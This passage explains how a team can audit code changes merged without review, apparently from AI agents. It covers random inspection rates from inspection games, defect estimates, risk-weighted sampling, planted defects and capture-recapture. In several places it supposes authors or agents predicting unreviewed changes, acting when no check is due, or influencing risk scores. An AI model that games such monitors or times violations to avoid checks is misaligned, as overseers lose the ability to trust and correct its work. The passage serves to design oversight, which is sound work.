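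According to *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020), a good checking policy is much harder to find when people compete for a limited number of places than when everyone past a threshold qualifies. Exempting every change below a fixed score from human review may therefore be easier to protect against manipulation than exempting the 1,000 lowest-scoring changes each week.

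### Why some checks should be random

If a team reviews changes strictly in order of risk, an author who can predict the order can also predict which changes nobody will read. Inspection games model this kind of problem, and researchers have applied them to arms control and tax audits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains why the inspector should choose at random. If the inspector's schedule were predictable, the other side would break the rules when no inspection was due and comply when one was, so the inspections would waste effort.

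Suppose an undetected violation gains 1 and a detected one loses 9, compared with obeying the rules. Violating has an expected value of (1 − p) × 1 − p × 9, where p is the probability of inspection. This is zero when

**p = gain ÷ (gain + loss) = 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%**

The inspector can announce this rate in advance. In von Stengel's model, the other side then obeys the rules while inspections remain, and any rate slightly above 10% makes obeying them strictly better than breaking them. So a team can publish how often it checks, as long as nobody can predict which changes it will pick.

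The inspector in this model has a fixed number of inspections, and the other side can count them and break the rules without being caught once they run out. A team that allows 20 random checks a week and uses them up by Wednesday has the same weakness. Giving every change an independent 10% chance of being checked avoids this, though the workload will vary from week to week.

The model also assumes that every inspection catches the violation. If inspections caught only half of violations, a team would have to check 20% of changes to get the same deterrent effect. Deterrence works only on authors who respond to incentives. Most defects are mistakes, and the main reason to check for mistakes at random is to estimate how many there are.

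### Estimating how many defects escaped

Suppose 8,000 changes merge without review in three months. A script picks 400 of them at random, and reviewers find defects in four.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of checked changes with a defect that reviewers found | 4 ÷ 400 = 1% |
| Share with any defect, if the catch rate is 50% | 1% ÷ 0.5 = 2% |
| Estimated number of escaped defects | 2% × 8,000 = 160 |

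Each defective change counts as one defect. The uncertainty is large because four is a small count. Even if the catch rate is exactly 50%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40 to 410 escaped defects. If the catch rate is 25%, the central estimate doubles to 320.

If reviewers find no defects in the 400 checks, the 3/n rule applied earlier to Meta's runbooks gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/400, or 0.75%, on the share of changes with a defect that reviewers would notice. At that rate, the chance of finding none is (1 − 0.0075)^400, or about 5%. The bound corresponds to 60 noticeable defects among the 8,000 changes. If reviewers catch 50% of defects, the bound on all escaped defects is 120.

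The script should pick changes only after the author has submitted them. Reviewers also have to check every change it picks, because if they skip the longest ones, the estimate covers only the shorter ones. Hiding the risk scores from reviewers would help too, since they may read a change more quickly if its score is low.

### Repeated defects and a single severe one

Random checks are good at revealing a repeated problem. Suppose an agent submits 60 bad changes and a team checks 5% of all changes with a 50% catch rate. Each bad change has a 2.5% chance of detection, so the chance of finding at least one is

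**1 − (1 − 0.025)^60 = 78%**

After finding one bad change, the team can search the agent's other changes for the same fault. But on average, the agent will have submitted about 40 bad changes by the time the team first detects one.

The 78% figure is right only if reviewers' misses are independent. Suppose instead that all 60 changes break the same obscure rule, and there is a 50% chance that nobody on the team knows it. The random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these changes, but the chance that anyone recognises the fault would be about 48%.

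If only one change is bad, the chance of catching it is 2.5%, and checking every change would raise that only to 50%. The estimated defect rate wouldn't reveal it either, because one defect among 8,000 changes hardly affects the rate. If a single defect in some code could expose all customers' data, the team should review every change to that code, as Meta does with some sensitive code. The team should also test each change in several ways and release it gradually.

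### Better labels for the next predictor

A team that reviews only high-scoring changes learns little about the others, so its next predictor may repeat the mistakes of the last one. The US tax agency, the IRS, has the same problem. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IRS audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year. It uses these audits, rather than the ones it selects by risk, to train its risk model and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid.

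Henderson and colleagues used past tax returns to test whether one set of audits could do both jobs. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

| Selection | Unpaid tax found | Average bias of the estimate | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, with 10% picked at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
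| Random, with better odds for risky returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The first three methods did about equally well at finding unpaid tax, given the uncertainty. Selecting a tenth at random cut the bias by more than half. Risk-weighted selection, which favours risky returns, almost eliminated the bias, but its individual estimates varied widely. The typical error, counting both bias and variation, is about 10% with the random tenth, 19% without it and 31% with risk-weighted selection. Henderson and colleagues still prefer risk-weighted selection because public agencies often need unbiased estimates, but a software team may prefer a small bias to a very unstable estimate.

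Risk-weighted selection avoids bias by dividing each result by its chance of selection. Suppose a team reviews a random half of its 1,000 riskiest changes and finds 40 defects, then reviews a random 2% of the other 9,000 and finds two. Each reviewed change in the first group represents two changes, and each in the second represents 50. The estimate is 40 × 2 + 2 × 50 = 180 noticeable defects, or 1.8% of all changes. Without this adjustment, the rate would appear to be 6.2% (42 out of 680). One more defect found in the second group would add 50 to the estimate, which is why this method's results vary so much.

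The team can use the same weights when it retrains its predictor. With random checks, the predictor's scores no longer distort which changes get labeled. The labels also arrive within days instead of months. But if reviewers catch only about half of the defective changes, they will label the rest clean, so the team should still correct labels when someone finds a bug later.

Random checks also test the current scores. If a predictor gives the sampled changes an average risk of 0.5%, but the checks imply that 2% are defective, the scores are too low. This could be because the code has changed or because authors have started to influence the scores. The team would need to read the missed changes to find out why.

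### Measuring the catch rate

All these estimates depend on the catch rate. A team can measure it by planting known defects in changes and counting how many of them reviewers find. If reviewers find 10 out of 20, the estimate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 73%. With 50 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 40% and 60%. The team has to keep these changes from merging, and should tell reviewers that it sometimes plants defects, but not when.

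Planted defects also need to be as hard to find as real ones. If reviewers find 80% of the planted defects but only 50% of real ones, the team would estimate 100 escaped defects instead of 160 in the earlier example.

A second method, capture-recapture, needs no planted defects. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces its use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects found by each inspector as one capture. If one reviewer finds n₁ defects, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

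**N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1**

Suppose two reviewers read the same changes separately. One finds 12 defects and the other finds 10, including six that the first also found. The formula gives about 19 defects in total. The reviewers found 16 different ones, so about three remain. The first reviewer found six of the second's 10 defects, a catch rate of about 60%, and the second found six of the first's 12, or about 50%.

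The team has to confirm each defect and record who found it. If two of the second reviewer's ten findings were false alarms, the corrected total would be about 16. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers a method that doesn't require a record of which defects both inspectors found, but says estimates should be more precise with one.

The larger problem is that some defects are harder to find than others. In the earlier example with 100 defects, each AI reviewer caught 60, but 30 were in a shared blind spot. Two such reviewers would have about 51 defects in common, and capture-recapture would estimate a total of about 70. The estimate would leave out the 30 defects that neither can find, so each reviewer's catch rate would appear to be 86% instead of 60%. A person with relevant knowledge would therefore be a better second reviewer than another copy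 of the same model.

Some versions of the method allow for such differences. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four types of model, depending on whether defects differ in difficulty and whether reviewers differ in ability. But according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), suitable estimates require at least four inspectors, and few teams can spare four people for one change. The estimates also require enough defects to compare, and four defects in 400 random checks are too few. A team could pool several months of results or use its high-risk changes, although the catch rate may be different for high-risk changes.

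### Dividing the budget between ranked and random review

Random checks reduce the number of defects found by less than it might seem, because they replace the ranked reviews least likely to find one. Suppose a team can review 500 changes a month, all of similar length, and catches half the defects in the changes it reviews. If 6% of the 50 lowest-ranked changes it would review are defective, reviewing them finds 1.5 defects on average. Reviewing 50 random changes with a 2% defect rate finds 0.5. Using a tenth of its reviews for random checks therefore means the team finds about one fewer defect a month.

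But a team learns slowly from 50 checks a month. To narrow the range to between about 0.6 and 1.6 times the estimate, reviewers would have to find around 16 defects. At one defect per 100 checks, that would take 1,600 checks, or 32 months, by which time the agent would probably be out of date. A small team can use random checks to notice a serious problem, but not to measure a low defect rate precisely. A company that merges tens of thousands of changes a month could collect 1,600 checks in a few weeks.

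A team could vary the share of changes it checks at random, raising it when it adopts a new agent version or first lets changes merge without review, and lowering it as results accumulate. It could also give changes that could cause larger losses a higher chance of selection, as long as every change has some chance and the team records that chance so it can weight the results. Code where one defect would be disastrous should have its own part of the review budget, because neither a low score nor a 5% chance of a check is enough protection.
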